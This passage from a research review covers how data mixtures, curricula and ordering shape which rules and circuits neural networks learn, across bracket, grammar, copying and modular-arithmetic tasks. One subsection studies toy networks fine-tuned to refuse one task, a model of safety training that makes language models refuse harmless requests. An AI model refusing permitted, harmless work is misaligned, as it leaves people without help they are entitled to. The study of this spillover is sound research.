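A network's starting representations can also affect how soon it generalises. *Let Me Grok for You* (2025) trained a small model first and used its number embeddings to initialise a larger one, which could then skip the stage of pure memorisation when trained on the same data. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, gave a transformer's representations different kinds of prior structure and found that the delay before generalisation depended on whether the structure suited the task. Neither experiment changed the data schedule. They suggest that much of the delay is the time a network takes to form useful representations.

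In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained one transformer, the teacher, on arithmetic modulo 113 until it generalised. They then trained a second on arithmetic modulo 107 to match the teacher's output probabilities as well as the correct answers. With 20% of the pairs as training data, the second transformer generalised quickly. Without the teacher, it had not generalised after 30,000 training steps.

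They describe generalisation below about 25% of the pairs as impossible without this help. But Varma and colleagues trained a network on 1,532 pairs, 12% of the total, and it generalised fully after about 18 million epochs. The two studies used different moduli and settings, but the contrast suggests that at least some apparent data thresholds are limits on training time. The teacher may therefore have greatly sped up a change that would have happened anyway. It also supplied information that the training labels did not contain, so its effect can't be attributed to a schedule.

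In the same study, a network that had generalised modulo 113 then trained on modulo 107 without a teacher. It generalised on the new task without the usual delay, but almost immediately lost its accuracy on the old one. When the researchers added the teacher's outputs in the second stage, the network kept nearly perfect accuracy on the old task while learning the new one.

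## Can data select between two rules that fit equally well?

A network that has only memorised its training examples fails on new ones, so an ordinary test detects this. But if two general rules agree on every ordinary example, in training and in testing, only an out-of-distribution test can distinguish them. Several experiments have used tasks with two such rules to find out whether the training data can determine which one a network learns. The experiments deliberately vary which examples the network sees, or how much each one counts, but not their order. Order varies only through random shuffling, and one of the studies measures the effect of shuffling separately.

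### Counting brackets or checking their nesting

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained small transformers to label strings of up to 40 brackets as True or False. Two rules fit the training labels:

- **Counting:** a string is True if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- **Nesting:** a string is True if the numbers are equal and, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

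A string can be drawn as a path that steps up for "(" and down for ")". The counting rule requires the path to end at height zero, and the nesting rule also requires it never to dip below zero. The string "(())" passes both rules and "()))" fails both, but "))((" passes only the counting rule. Half of the 200,000 training strings passed both rules, and the other half failed both. Li and colleagues kept strings like "))((" for the out-of-distribution test. A network's score is the share of these test strings that it labels False, so a network that follows the counting rule scores 0 and one that follows the nesting rule scores 1.

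The 270 trained models differed in depth, number of attention heads, strength of weight decay, initial weights and the order of their training data. All of them labelled at least 99% of ordinary test strings correctly, but their scores on the strings that reveal which rule a model learned ranged from 0 to 1.

| Layers (90 models each) | Models scoring exactly 0 | Models scoring at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
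| 1 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 |

Li and colleagues describe the models as clustering around distinct rules, but the clusters are loose. Only 53% settled below 0.2 or above 0.8 before training ended, and just three models labelled every revealing string False.

A third cluster of models labelled the revealing strings by their first bracket alone. It contained 18 of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay. That shortcut would fail on half of the ordinary False strings, so these models must have used something else on those strings. All the one-layer models trained with weight decay learned to count. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training and that weight decay normally removes it.

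Weight decay also pushed three-layer models towards counting, but it pushed two-layer models towards nesting, so neither rule is simpler for every network. The number of heads had no detectable effect. Changing only the shuffle affected the score about as much as changing only the initial weights.

The score measures behaviour, and the circuits behind it were harder to identify. At the end of a string, some attention heads attended to positions according to whether the path was below zero there. Of the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96% scored above 0.5. Li and colleagues then forced all heads to spread their attention evenly. Models with heads that consistently picked out the below-zero positions became worse at rejecting the revealing strings, as expected. But models with a related type of head, which picked out those positions only when the string also ended below zero,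 became better at rejecting them. This second type of head predicted the nesting rule even though it made models worse at applying it.

### The local learning coefficient

Li and colleagues varied the network and the training settings. Wang and Murfet kept these fixed and changed the training strings to try to control which rule the network learned. They aimed to make the unwanted rule more complex, as measured by the local learning coefficient (LLC).

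Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define this measure by the amount of room around a solution. Take a network's trained weights $w^*$ and all the nearby weights whose loss is within a small tolerance $\epsilon$ of the loss at $w^*$. Apart from a possible logarithmic factor, the volume of this region shrinks as

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. For example, a model with two weights and the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ has a disc of good weights around zero. Halving the tolerance halves the disc's area, so $\lambda = 1$. With the loss $w_1^2 w_2^4$, either weight can change freely while the other stays at zero. Here $\lambda = 1/4$, and halving the tolerance leaves 84% of the area. A lower LLC means that the loss constrains the weights less tightly, and in this sense the solution is simpler.

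Nobody can measure such a volume directly in a network with thousands of weights. Lau and colleagues instead run a noisy form of gradient descent that stays near $w^*$, and measure how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $L_n$ is the average training loss, and $\beta$ controls how far the noise can push the weights.

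### Why a Bayesian learner prefers the lower value

A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of weights. It gives every possible setting a probability, in proportion to its probability before training multiplied by $e^{-nL_n(w)}$. If two regions contain equally good solutions, the roomier one collects more of the total. For the regions around solutions A and B, the leading terms are

$$\log\frac{P_A}{P_B} \approx n\,(L_B - L_A) + (\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\log n$$

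When the losses are equal, only the LLCs matter. For 200,000 training strings, $\log n$ is 12.2, so an LLC lower by 1 makes solution A about 200,000 times as probable as B. But the LLCs decide the outcome only when the losses are very nearly equal. A difference of 0.0001 in average loss contributes 20 to the right-hand side, which outweighs the 12.2 from the LLCs.

A solution's LLC depends on the data as well as on the weights. Changing the mixture of strings reshapes the loss around each solution, even if both rules still label every string correctly. A researcher can therefore use the mixture to influence which rule the network learns.

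### From susceptibilities to a new dataset

The next step is to predict how each string would change each solution's LLC. Let $\phi$ be some quantity that depends on the weights, and let $\mu$ be its average over the weights near a solution. In the bracket task, $\phi$ is the rise in loss, so $\mu$ is the LLC up to a constant factor. The susceptibility of $\phi$ to a string $x$ is the rate at which $\mu$ changes as the data shift slightly towards $x$, again up to a constant. It equals a covariance:

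$$\chi_x = -\text{Cov}(\phi,\ \ell_x - L)$$

where $\ell_x$ is the loss on $x$ and $L$ is the average loss over the data.

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) explains that a researcher can therefore estimate the effect of a data change without retraining. Giving $x$ more weight makes parameter settings with an unusually high loss on $x$ less probable. If those settings also tend to have a high $\phi$, the average of $\phi$ falls. The researcher can check whether high loss on $x$ and high $\phi$ occur together by using parameter settings sampled with the original data. A positive $\chi_x$ predicts that adding copies of $x$ will make the solution more complex.

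Putting the susceptibilities in a matrix $\chi$, with a row for each quantity and a column for each string, gives the response to any small change $dh$ in the data:

$$d\mu = \chi\,dh$$

Wang and Murfet turn this round. They choose the change $d\mu$ that they want and compute the data change that should produce it:

$$dh = \chi^{+}d\mu$$

The pseudoinverse, $\chi^{+}$, gives the smallest data change that would produce the target, or come closest to it if no change can produce it exactly. This method is called patterning.

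In the bracket task the matrix has two rows, $\chi^N$ for nesting and $\chi^C$ for counting. To favour nesting, the target lowers its LLC by $\epsilon$ and raises that of counting by $\epsilon$. The solution is

$$dh = \frac{\epsilon}{ac-b^2}\left[(a+b)\,\chi^{C} - (b+c)\,\chi^{N}\right]$$

where $a$ and $c$ are the sums of the squared entries in the nesting and counting rows, and $b$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. If $a = c$, this simplifies to

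$$dh = \frac{\epsilon}{a-b}\left(\chi^{C} - \chi^{N}\right)$$

so each string's weight changes in proportion to the gap between its two susceptibilities. Suppose three strings have nesting susceptibilities of 2, 0 and 1 and counting susceptibilities of 0, 2 and 1. The formula lowers the weight of the first by $\epsilon/2$, raises that of the second by $\epsilon/2$ and leaves the third alone, because it affects both rules equally.

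### Retraining on the new strings

Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 training strings in 30 of Li and colleagues' models. They averaged over the three models with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, then looked for strings with large gaps. Two types stood out, and both types are False under either rule:

- **"Almost nested"** strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". More of them should raise the LLC of nesting.
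- **"Almost equal"** strings have two brackets too many of one kind, and their paths run mostly below zero, as in "))()". More of them should raise the LLC of counting.

Wang and Murfet generated new strings of each type and swapped them in for ordinary False strings, rather than applying the computed weights string by string. In one dataset, two copies each of 18,300 almost-nested strings replaced 36,600 False strings. In the other, four copies each of 19,000 almost-equal strings replaced 67,100. They then trained 100 models on each dataset, using ten sets of initial weights and ten shuffles. They also estimated the LLCs of 15 of the existing models on each dataset.

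| Training data | LLC of nesting solutions | LLC of counting solutions | Mean score of 100 new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged | 0.310 |
| Almost-nested strings added | rose substantially | hardly changed | 0.004 |
| Almost-equal strings added | fell substantially | fell less | 0.497 |

With the almost-nested strings, all 100 models learned to count, and the LLCs changed as predicted. This is a strong result, because the two rules agree on every added string. With the almost-equal strings, more models learned nesting, but not for the predicted reason. The strings were supposed to make counting more complex, but both solutions became simpler. Nesting simplified much more than counting, so the gap between them still moved in the intended direction.

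Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a theory of very small changes. Only about 0.5% of randomly generated strings are almost nested and 3.7% almost equal, so both datasets were far from the original. The choice of strings may also have contributed. The strings with the largest gaps in favour of nesting were True ones, but they had no obvious pattern, so Wang and Murfet used False strings with gaps nearly as large.

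Both results may have a simpler explanation that would not require calculating LLCs. An almost-equal string usually breaks the nesting rule early and often, while its count is only slightly wrong, so it is easy to reject by checking the nesting and harder to reject by counting. An almost-nested string breaks the nesting rule only at its last two brackets. However, these strings were first noticed through their susceptibilities. No comparison dataset contained extra copies of random False strings, but duplication alone is unlikely to have pushed the models in opposite directions.

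In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues tried the method on a 9-billion-parameter reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers. The model tended to favour long, heavily formatted answers, so they reweighted its 74,508 training comparisons to reduce this tendency. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on test pairs where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on pairs where the better answer did. The model seems to have relied less on style, but its overall accuracy hardly changed.

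These changes were also too large for the theory to cover. About 5% of the computed weights were negative, and for those examples Wang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They rely on the theory only for the direction of the change, and treat its success with changes this large as an experimental finding.

### Does gradient descent behave like a Bayesian learner?

The argument from LLCs applies to Bayesian learning, but these networks learned by gradient descent. Wang and Murfet call the correspondence between the two kinds of learning a hypothesis, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the theory is exact only for the Bayesian case. In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) sees little reason in advance to expect gradient descent to find solutions with a low LLC, but growing evidence that it does.

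Larsson offers a partial explanation, which assumes that the loss function is very smooth, the weights have reached zero loss, the learning rate is very small, and random noise is equally strong in every direction. Under these conditions, Larsson's analysis suggests that the weights drift towards regions with a lower LLC, and that the pull grows without limit near them. Larsson has not proved that the full process converges to this drift.

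Lau and colleagues found that training settings also affect the LLC. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led an image classifier to solutions with lower LLCs. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) argue that the weights found by gradient descent approximately follow a modified Bayesian distribution, which accounts for some regions being easier to reach than others.

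This qualification matters for data order because order can affect the result only through the path the weights take. A Bayesian learner reaches the same final probabilities whatever order it sees the data in, so the theory can help choose a mixture of data but not a sequence. In these experiments Wang and Murfet set the mixture once, at the start, though they hope to adjust the data during training in future work.

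### Word order or sentence structure

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found that the data mixture also determines which of two grammar rules a network learns. Their transformers learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network can do this with a word-order rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb (such as "does") to the front, or with a hierarchical rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary and is correct in English. Both rules give the same result on every training question. They give different results on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the word-order rule moves "doesn't".

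Sentences of that kind have a centre-embedded clause, one that interrupts the main clause. They would reveal the rule, so they could not appear among the training questions. But the networks were also trained to copy statements unchanged, and these could include centre-embedded clauses. Qin and colleagues kept the questions the same and varied the statements, with 50 seeds for each version. No network learned the hierarchical rule without centre-embedded statements, but most did when all the statements were centre-embedded. Every network answered the ordinary test questions perfectly.

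Small changes in the mixture had large effects. When all 50,000 statements were centre-embedded, replacing just 1% with right-branching ones, in which the extra clause comes at the end, sharply reduced hierarchical generalisation. Networks reliably learned the word-order rule when 99% of the statements were right-branching, but followed neither rule when all of them were.

A second task, changing verbs from the past to the present tense, gave a similar result. In "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the network had to change "smiled" to "smiles", to agree with "zebra", but the word-order rule would give "smile". With the total number of training sentences fixed, raising the share of centre-embedded ones from 5% to 50% led most networks to learn the hierarchical rule. Neither task tested the effect of order alone.

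Some mixtures made the choice of rule unstable. Qin and colleagues measured each network's out-of-distribution accuracy every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the changes between consecutive tests. In the question task, runs whose accuracy changed little ended near 0% or 100%, so they had settled on one rule. Mixing the two kinds of statement more evenly produced more runs that swung between the rules while their training loss and ordinary accuracy stayed steady, so the rule that such a run seems to have learned depends on when training stops.

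The variety of sentence structures also mattered. When the centre-embedded statements had fewer than 5 structures, networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures like those they had seen. With 5 to 20 structures, the networks were often unstable, and with 50 or more, they reliably learned the general rule.

Li and colleagues examined 79 networks trained on the question task. In 59 of them, an early head attended strongly to the main clause's auxiliary just before the question began, and these networks were more likely to follow the hierarchical rule. Ablating these heads changed average accuracy on the revealing sentences by less than one percentage point. The attention pattern helps predict which rule a network has learned, but applying that rule does not seem to depend on it.

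## Does learning tasks in turn give separate circuits?

When two rules fit the same data, a network can learn one and ignore the other. Other tasks require it to learn both and work out which one applies to each input. The rules may then share a circuit or have separate circuits, and the order in which the network learns them could affect which happens.

### Copying the first or the last symbol

In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings of five symbols from an alphabet of 50. Each input contains four strings with answers, then a fifth string whose answer the network must predict. Every answer is the string's first symbol in a copy-first input, as in "kqzbn:k", and its last symbol in a copy-last input, as in "oebmq:q". The network has to infer the rule from the four examples.

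Training lasted 120 epochs, with 20,000 sequences in each. In the gradual runs, 90% of the sequences were copy-last for the first 10 epochs. This share then fell steadily to 50% by epoch 90 and stayed there. In the constant runs, the share was 50% throughout.

All 100 gradual runs reached at least 90% accuracy on new sequences of both kinds, but only 22 of the 100 constant runs did. The other 78 stayed near 50%. The networks in those runs had learned that the answer is the first or last symbol, but not how to tell which, and they lowered their training loss further by memorising the training sequences.

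Memorisation doesn't seem to explain why the constant runs failed. When the researchers generated new sequences for every epoch, 19 of 20 gradual runs still succeeded, but none of the 20 constant runs did. Bruijns and colleagues suggest that partly memorising a fixed set may help a network find the general solution. The failures also depended on the training settings, since constant runs succeeded consistently at a few of those tested.

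### Two circuits, or a default answer?

To see how the successful networks solved the tasks, Bruijns and colleagues replaced the second layer's attention output with its average over many inputs. In the constant runs, accuracy fell to 51.9% on copy-first and 42.9% on copy-last. In the gradual runs, it fell to 2.06% on copy-first but stayed at 99.1% on copy-last. The researchers conclude that networks trained the constant way use one pathway for both tasks, while networks trained the gradual way use a more specialised pathway for each.

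The ablation alone does not establish this. The first and last symbols of a random string match 2% of the time, so a network that always copied the last symbol would score 2% on copy-first and 100% on copy-last. The gradual networks scored almost exactly this. Without second-layer attention, they probably gave the last symbol whatever the examples showed, a natural default because their training began with 90% copy-last data. The constant networks scored roughly what they would by choosing between the two symbols without knowing the rule. Both kinds of network may therefore need second-layer attention to tell the rules apart, and differ in what they do without it.

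Activation patching gives better evidence. The researchers changed the four example answers in an input to fit the other rule, which made the networks switch rules. They then restored one component's activity from the original run. The table shows the percentage of the lost accuracy that returned.

| Restored activity in the second layer | Gradual, copy-first | Gradual, copy-last | Constant, copy-first | Constant, copy-last |
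|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention keys | 81.2 | 39.0 | 99.8 | 99.3 |
| Attention values | 19.7 | 19.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Keys and values | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Input to the feed-forward part | 54.9 | 89.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In the constant networks, the attention keys carry nearly all the information about the rule, and the feed-forward part contributes almost nothing. The gradual networks use both, relying more on the keys for copy-first and more on the feed-forward part for copy-last. The two kinds of network have almost the same accuracy, so this difference in mechanism doesn't show in their ordinary answers.

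The gradual networks' circuits are still not fully separate. Each route partly restores the other task, and the feed-forward part's input includes the output of second-layer attention. The networks also varied widely, with standard deviations across gradual runs of between 21 and 37 percentage points for the keys and the feed-forward part.

### Teaching a network to refuse one task

Bruijns and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks to answer one of the two tasks with a refusal symbol. They intended this as a simple model of safety training, which can make language models refuse harmless requests. The refused task made up 90% of the fine-tuning data, and the task the network was supposed to keep doing made up the other 10%.

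The gradual networks learned to refuse one task while rarely refusing the other. Early in fine-tuning, the constant networks also refused much of the other task, but their accuracy on it later recovered. Patching suggested that refusal built on the existing circuits. In constant networks, copying the second-layer keys from an input of the refused task was enough to trigger a refusal. In gradual networks, the keys, values and feed-forward part all contributed.

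The researchers repeated the experiment with different learning rates, batch sizes, widths and other settings. Networks with more specialised components refused the wrong task less, with a correlation of −0.70 for two-layer networks and −0.21 for four-layer ones. Specialisation accounts for about half of the variation in refusal among the two-layer networks but only 4% among the four-layer ones. These figures pool both schedules, so part of the correlation may come from other effects of the schedule. However, the few constant runs that developed specialised components also refused the wrong task less.

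### Was the order of the data responsible?

The two schedules differed in how much of each task they included. Over the whole run, copy-first made up a third of the gradual networks' data and half of the constant networks'. Starting with mostly copy-first data worked just as well, and all 30 runs succeeded, but this reversed the imbalance without removing it.

A further experiment shows that the mixture does not need to change during training. The researchers trained five networks on a constant mixture of 15% copy-first and 85% copy-last, and five on the reverse. All ten generalised, though more slowly than the gradual runs, and fine-tuning them to refuse one task had little effect on the other. The researchers think an uneven mixture works like a curriculum because the network learns the more common task first. If so, it matters that the network learns the tasks in turn, and reweighting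 the data can achieve this without a schedule.

The imbalance between the tasks might also be responsible for the specialised pathways. A schedule that ran from 90:10 to 10:90, followed by a 50:50 stage, would give both tasks equal exposure while still introducing them in turn. A longer 50:50 stage would also show whether the specialised pathways last, since the gradual runs trained at 50:50 for only 30 epochs.

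The selection problem described earlier can't explain the ablation scores, even though the comparison is between all 100 gradual runs and only the 22 constant runs that succeeded. If those 22 seeds favoured a shared pathway under any schedule, they would also score about 43% on copy-last after ablation in the gradual condition, and the average over all 100 gradual runs could not exceed 87%. The actual average was 99.1%. The comparison doesn't show which circuits the 78 failed constant runs would have formed if they had eventually succeeded.

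The advantage in generalisation also held in four-layer networks, across most of the settings tested.

### Sentences that follow or break rules

Bruijns and colleagues did match exposure in their second experiment. They trained four-layer transformers on invented one-sentence profiles, each giving five details about a person, such as a name, a home city, a language, a job or a pet. Five rules restrict which details can go together. For example, anyone named Alice must be a builder, but anyone with a pet crane must be a doctor, even if their name is Alice.

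In the constant runs, 40% of the training profiles broke a rule. In the gradual runs, this share rose from 5% to 80% over 800 epochs and also averaged 40%. Both groups then trained for 200 epochs on profiles that broke no rules. Each schedule used 20 seeds.

When the networks wrote profiles freely after this last stage, almost none of the profiles broke a rule, whichever schedule the network had followed. The researchers also tested the networks on 250 prompts that each triggered one rule and stopped just before the word it determines, such as "This person is named Alice and works as a". On these prompts, the constant networks gave rule-breaking answers a higher probability than the gradual networks did. One likely reason the two tests gave different results is that a network writing freely can stay close to its training profiles, but the training data never contained these prompts.

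When the share of rule-breaking profiles fell from 80% to 5% during training, the networks did as badly on the prompts as networks trained on 80% throughout. When the share rose instead, they did about as well as networks trained on 5% throughout. Both schedules had the same total exposure and final stage, so the difference is good evidence that order affected the result. Order may only have affected how fast the networks learned, though, because a longer final stage might have closed the gap.

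The internal difference was smaller than in the copying task. Networks in both groups detected the rule's trigger, such as the name Alice, mostly through attention in the first layer, but the gradual networks relied more on that attention. Blocking attention to the trigger in that layer made them break the rules much more often, and pasting the layer's attention output into a neutral prompt had a larger effect on their answers. They also followed the rules better before the ablation, so the ablation could reduce their performance further. The experiment shows that the order of the data can make a computation more localised, but not that it creates a separate circuit for each rule.

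### What a network learns first takes up more room

Bruijns and colleagues also compared the copying networks' internal activity on the two tasks. Just before refusal training, the activity for both tasks pointed in almost the same direction in constant networks, but in nearly perpendicular directions in gradual ones. Such comparisons need care, because the order in which a network learns two features can change how strongly it represents them without changing how well it computes them.

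In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to output two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The researchers measured how strongly a network represented a feature by calculating how much of the variance in the last hidden layer's activity the feature predicted. The networks computed both features perfectly on new inputs, but the easy one accounted for far more of the variance.

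Training on the hard feature first narrowed this gap but did not close it. Part of the remaining gap came from the measure, since a network can build the hard feature out of several intermediate patterns that the measure does not count. When the researchers counted activity related to any pattern of the four inputs, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first but stayed large in those that had trained on both at once. *Representation biases* (2025) concludes that learning order explains only part of the difference. The networks that started with one feature also had extra training on it, so the experiment did not test order alone.

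The bias has exceptions. One type of image classifier represented shape more strongly than colour, although shape was the slowest feature to learn. In the simpler networks, using dropout (randomly silencing units during training) with some optimizers slightly favoured the hard feature.

A weakly represented feature can still have its own effect on a network's output. Lampinen and colleagues shifted a network's activity along the direction for the hard feature, which was weakly represented, and the network changed its answer about that feature but not about the easy one. A researcher who looked only at the largest patterns of activity would have missed the hard feature, even though the network computed it perfectly.

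### Practising one task at a time

Psychologists call training blocked when people practise one task for a long stretch before switching, and interleaved when the tasks are mixed. In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines* (Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues, 2018), about 200 adults learned by trial and error which trees would grow in two gardens. Growth depended on how leafy a tree was in one garden and on how branchy it was in the other. Everyone had 200 trials per garden, so only the order differed. The final test used new trees, mixed the gardens at random and gave no feedback.

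People who had practised one garden and then the other did better on this test than people whose practice was interleaved, even though they had switched gardens only once before. Their errors suggest that they more often learned a separate rule for each garden. People whose practice was interleaved were more likely to use one compromise rule that combined leafiness and branchiness. When the researchers changed the rules so that each depended on a mixture of the two features, practising one garden at a time no longer improved accuracy, but people's boundaries between good and bad trees were still more accurate.

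Other studies of people support the result. *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* found that people predicted the next event in a story better with blocked training. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022) used brain imaging and found signs of separate task representations after blocked training.

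Ordinary neural networks show the opposite pattern. In the 2018 study, an image classifier learned both gardens with interleaved training, but with blocked training its accuracy on the first garden fell to chance after it learned the second. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (Flesch, Nagy and colleagues, 2023) examined the hidden units of a simpler network trained on a similar pair of tasks. After interleaved training, about 20% of the units responded to the relevant feature of only one task. After blocked training none did, and the network treated the first task as if it were the second.

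A difference in training schedule may explain why these networks seem to contradict the copying experiment, in which training on an equal mixture led to a shared pathway. In the gradual copying runs, the rarer task always made up at least 10% of the data, and both tasks were equally common at the end. Blocked training, by contrast, ends on one task alone, so the network no longer sees data that would preserve the other.

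The 2023 study reproduced the human pattern by adding two mechanisms to its network. The signal for the current task carried over slightly from one trial to the next, which made interleaved tasks interfere with each other. After each weight update, a second update strengthened the connections between the task signal and the hidden units active with it, so each task came to use its own units. The method required careful tuning, and the network forgot more when the blocks were longer.

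Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, offer another explanation, that people sometimes learn in a way that resembles in-context learning. In the task they used, a cartoon animal's colour gives its horizontal position and its species gives its vertical position, or the reverse. In an earlier study of this task, people saw 9 of the 25 combinations and had to place the rest. When the examples were blocked, covering one colour and then one species, 47 of 58 people succeeded, compared with 36 of 60 when the examples were interleaved.

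A network that learned the task by changing its weights did better with interleaved examples, because blocking made it forget. Networks that had learned to solve such tasks from examples in the input did better with blocked examples, as did two language models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. Russin and colleagues confirmed that the advantage in their own networks depended on having trained them on blocked examples, so in-context learning does not automatically favour blocking.

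### Sub-tasks within a single input

The arrangement of examples within an input can also affect which mechanism training produces. Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, studied this with a task made of two simpler ones. The network sees a number $x$ and must output

$$y = b^{a^x} \bmod P$$

where $P$ is a fixed prime number and "mod" means the remainder after division. The input does not state $a$ or $b$, so the network has to work out the task from examples.

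With $P = 7$, $a = 3$, $b = 5$ and $x = 2$, the exponent is $3^2 = 9$, and $5^9$ leaves a remainder of 6 after division by 7. The remainders of the powers of $b$ repeat every $P-1 = 6$ steps, so only the exponent's remainder after division by 6 matters. That remainder is 3, and $5^3 = 125$ also leaves 6. The two sub-tasks are $a^x \bmod P$ and $b^x \bmod P$. Feeding the answer to the first into the second gives the wrong result, since 9 mod 7 is 2 and $5^2$ leaves 4. The network therefore has to identify $a$ and $b$ from the sub-tasks and combine them in a new calculation.

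Lee and colleagues used $P = 59$ and trained eight-layer transformers on inputs of 24 examples each. In a "10-10-4" curriculum, each input has ten examples of the first sub-task, ten of the second and four of the full task. The comparison networks trained on the same kinds of examples, with the same weight for each task in the loss, but each input contained only one task. All tests used pairs of $a$ and $b$ that had not appeared together in training.

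The curriculum networks could often solve the full task before seeing any example of it, and they made fewer errors overall. During the full task, linear probes could read both $b$ and the intermediate value $a^x \bmod (P-1)$ from these networks' activity, most clearly in layers 5 and 6. Both values were much harder to read from the comparison networks.

The researchers tested whether the networks used the sub-tasks by following examples for one pair of numbers with the full task for a different pair. Networks trained on 10-10-4 or 8-8-8 inputs failed, and further examples of the full task did not help. Those trained on 4-4-16 inputs improved slightly as they saw more examples, so they could also learn the full task directly.

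Networks can mix these two strategies. In the 4-4-16 networks, probes could read the intermediate values at the first question of the full task, when only the sub-tasks could help, but much less well at later questions. The values were easier to read throughout when each input had fewer examples of the full task. The balance between the strategies also matched the order in which the networks learned the tasks. The 4-4-16 networks learned to solve the full task from its own examples before they learned the sub-tasks, whereas the 10-10-4 networks learned the sub-tasks first.

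The evidence for the mechanism comes from probes and behaviour, without patching or ablation, and the main results use only two data seeds. The benefit also depended on the task's value of $P$. Every curriculum reduced errors when $P = 37$, but only the one with eleven examples of each sub-task did when $P = 41$.

This experiment doesn't test the effect of order across training, because only the examples within each input had a set order and the inputs themselves arrived in random order. The effect of order within an input is also unclear, because the comparison networks never saw the sub-tasks and the full task together. Shuffling the same 24 examples within each input would show whether their order matters or only their presence.

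## What do solvable models predict about curricula?

A new schedule for a transformer usually changes several things at once, and comparing many schedules takes many training runs. In a solvable model, researchers can calculate the average result of any schedule, so they can change only the order of the examples. These models are much simpler than transformers, and each result depends on assumptions that may not hold in larger networks.

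### Easy examples in linear regression

The simplest model predicts a number $y$ as a weighted sum of its inputs, $w\cdot x$. Its loss on an example, $(w\cdot x-y)^2$, is convex, or bowl-shaped, so training cannot get stuck in a separate, worse minimum. Weinshall and two colleagues studied this case in Weinshall, Cohen and Amir (2018), *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning*. They defined an example's difficulty as the loss that remains at the best possible weights, $\bar w$:

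$$\Psi^2 = (\bar w\cdot x-y)^2$$

They proved that, on average, a step of gradient descent makes more progress towards $\bar w$ on an easy example than on a hard one. To see why, suppose that the only input is always 1 and the weight is a distance $\lambda$ from its best value. After one step with learning rate $\eta$, the expected squared distance is

$$(1-2\eta)^2\lambda^2 + 4\eta^2\Psi^2$$

The second term comes from the part of $y$ that no weight can predict. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, an example with $\Psi = 0$ reduces the squared distance from 1 to 0.64, while one with $\Psi = 2$ reduces it only to 0.80. Near the minimum, at $\lambda = 0.1$, the easy example still reduces the squared distance, but the hard one raises it from 0.01 to about 0.17.

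The curriculum in this theory samples easy examples more often at first and gradually returns to ordinary sampling, so it changes how often each example appears as well as the order. Because it ends up minimizing the same convex loss as shuffled training, it can change only how fast the weights approach the minimum.

Difficulty here amounts to noise in the labels, and the proof assumes that this noise is equally likely to raise or lower $y$. The easy examples alone then have the same best weights as the full dataset, so the theorem gives no reason to add the hard ones. This fits Wu and colleagues' experiments with scrambled labels, where some of the best schedules left out the mislabelled images.

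"Hard" can also mean that an example has a high loss under the current weights. Weinshall and colleagues proved that, among examples with equal $\Psi$ and with small enough steps, those with a higher current loss give faster progress. So the most useful examples are those that the best weights would fit well but the current weights fit poorly. Advice to start with easy examples and advice to concentrate on hard ones may conflict less than they seem to, if "hard" means something different in each.

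In the image-classification experiments, easy-first training was faster, especially at the beginning. It improved final accuracy only sometimes, mainly when the task was difficult, the regularisation was strong or the network was small.

### A student that must ignore some of its inputs

In a teacher–student model, one network (the student) learns from labels that another network (the teacher) produces by a known rule. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*, by Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, uses such a model. The teacher sums only a fraction $\rho$ of the $N$ inputs, usually half, with fixed weights and outputs the sign of the sum. The student also has a single layer, but it has weights on all the inputs and must learn which ones matter.

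Relevant inputs have a variance of 1 in every example. Irrelevant inputs have a variance of $\Delta$, which is typically 0 in easy examples and 1 in hard ones. An easy example is like an object on a plain background, and a hard one is like the same object in a cluttered scene.

When $N$ is very large, random fluctuations average out, and four numbers are enough to describe the student's progress:

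- $Q_r$, the squared size of the student's relevant weights, divided by $N$
- $Q_i$, the same for its irrelevant weights
- $R$, the overlap between the student's relevant weights and the teacher's
- $T$, the squared size of the teacher's weights, which stays fixed

The student's accuracy on new examples is

$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arcsin\frac{R}{\sqrt{T\,(Q_r+\Delta Q_i)}}$$

A student whose relevant weights match the teacher's exactly has 100% accuracy on easy examples. If its irrelevant weights are as large in total as its relevant ones ($Q_i = Q_r$), its accuracy on hard examples is 75%. Shrinking $Q_i$ to a tenth of $Q_r$ raises this to 90%.

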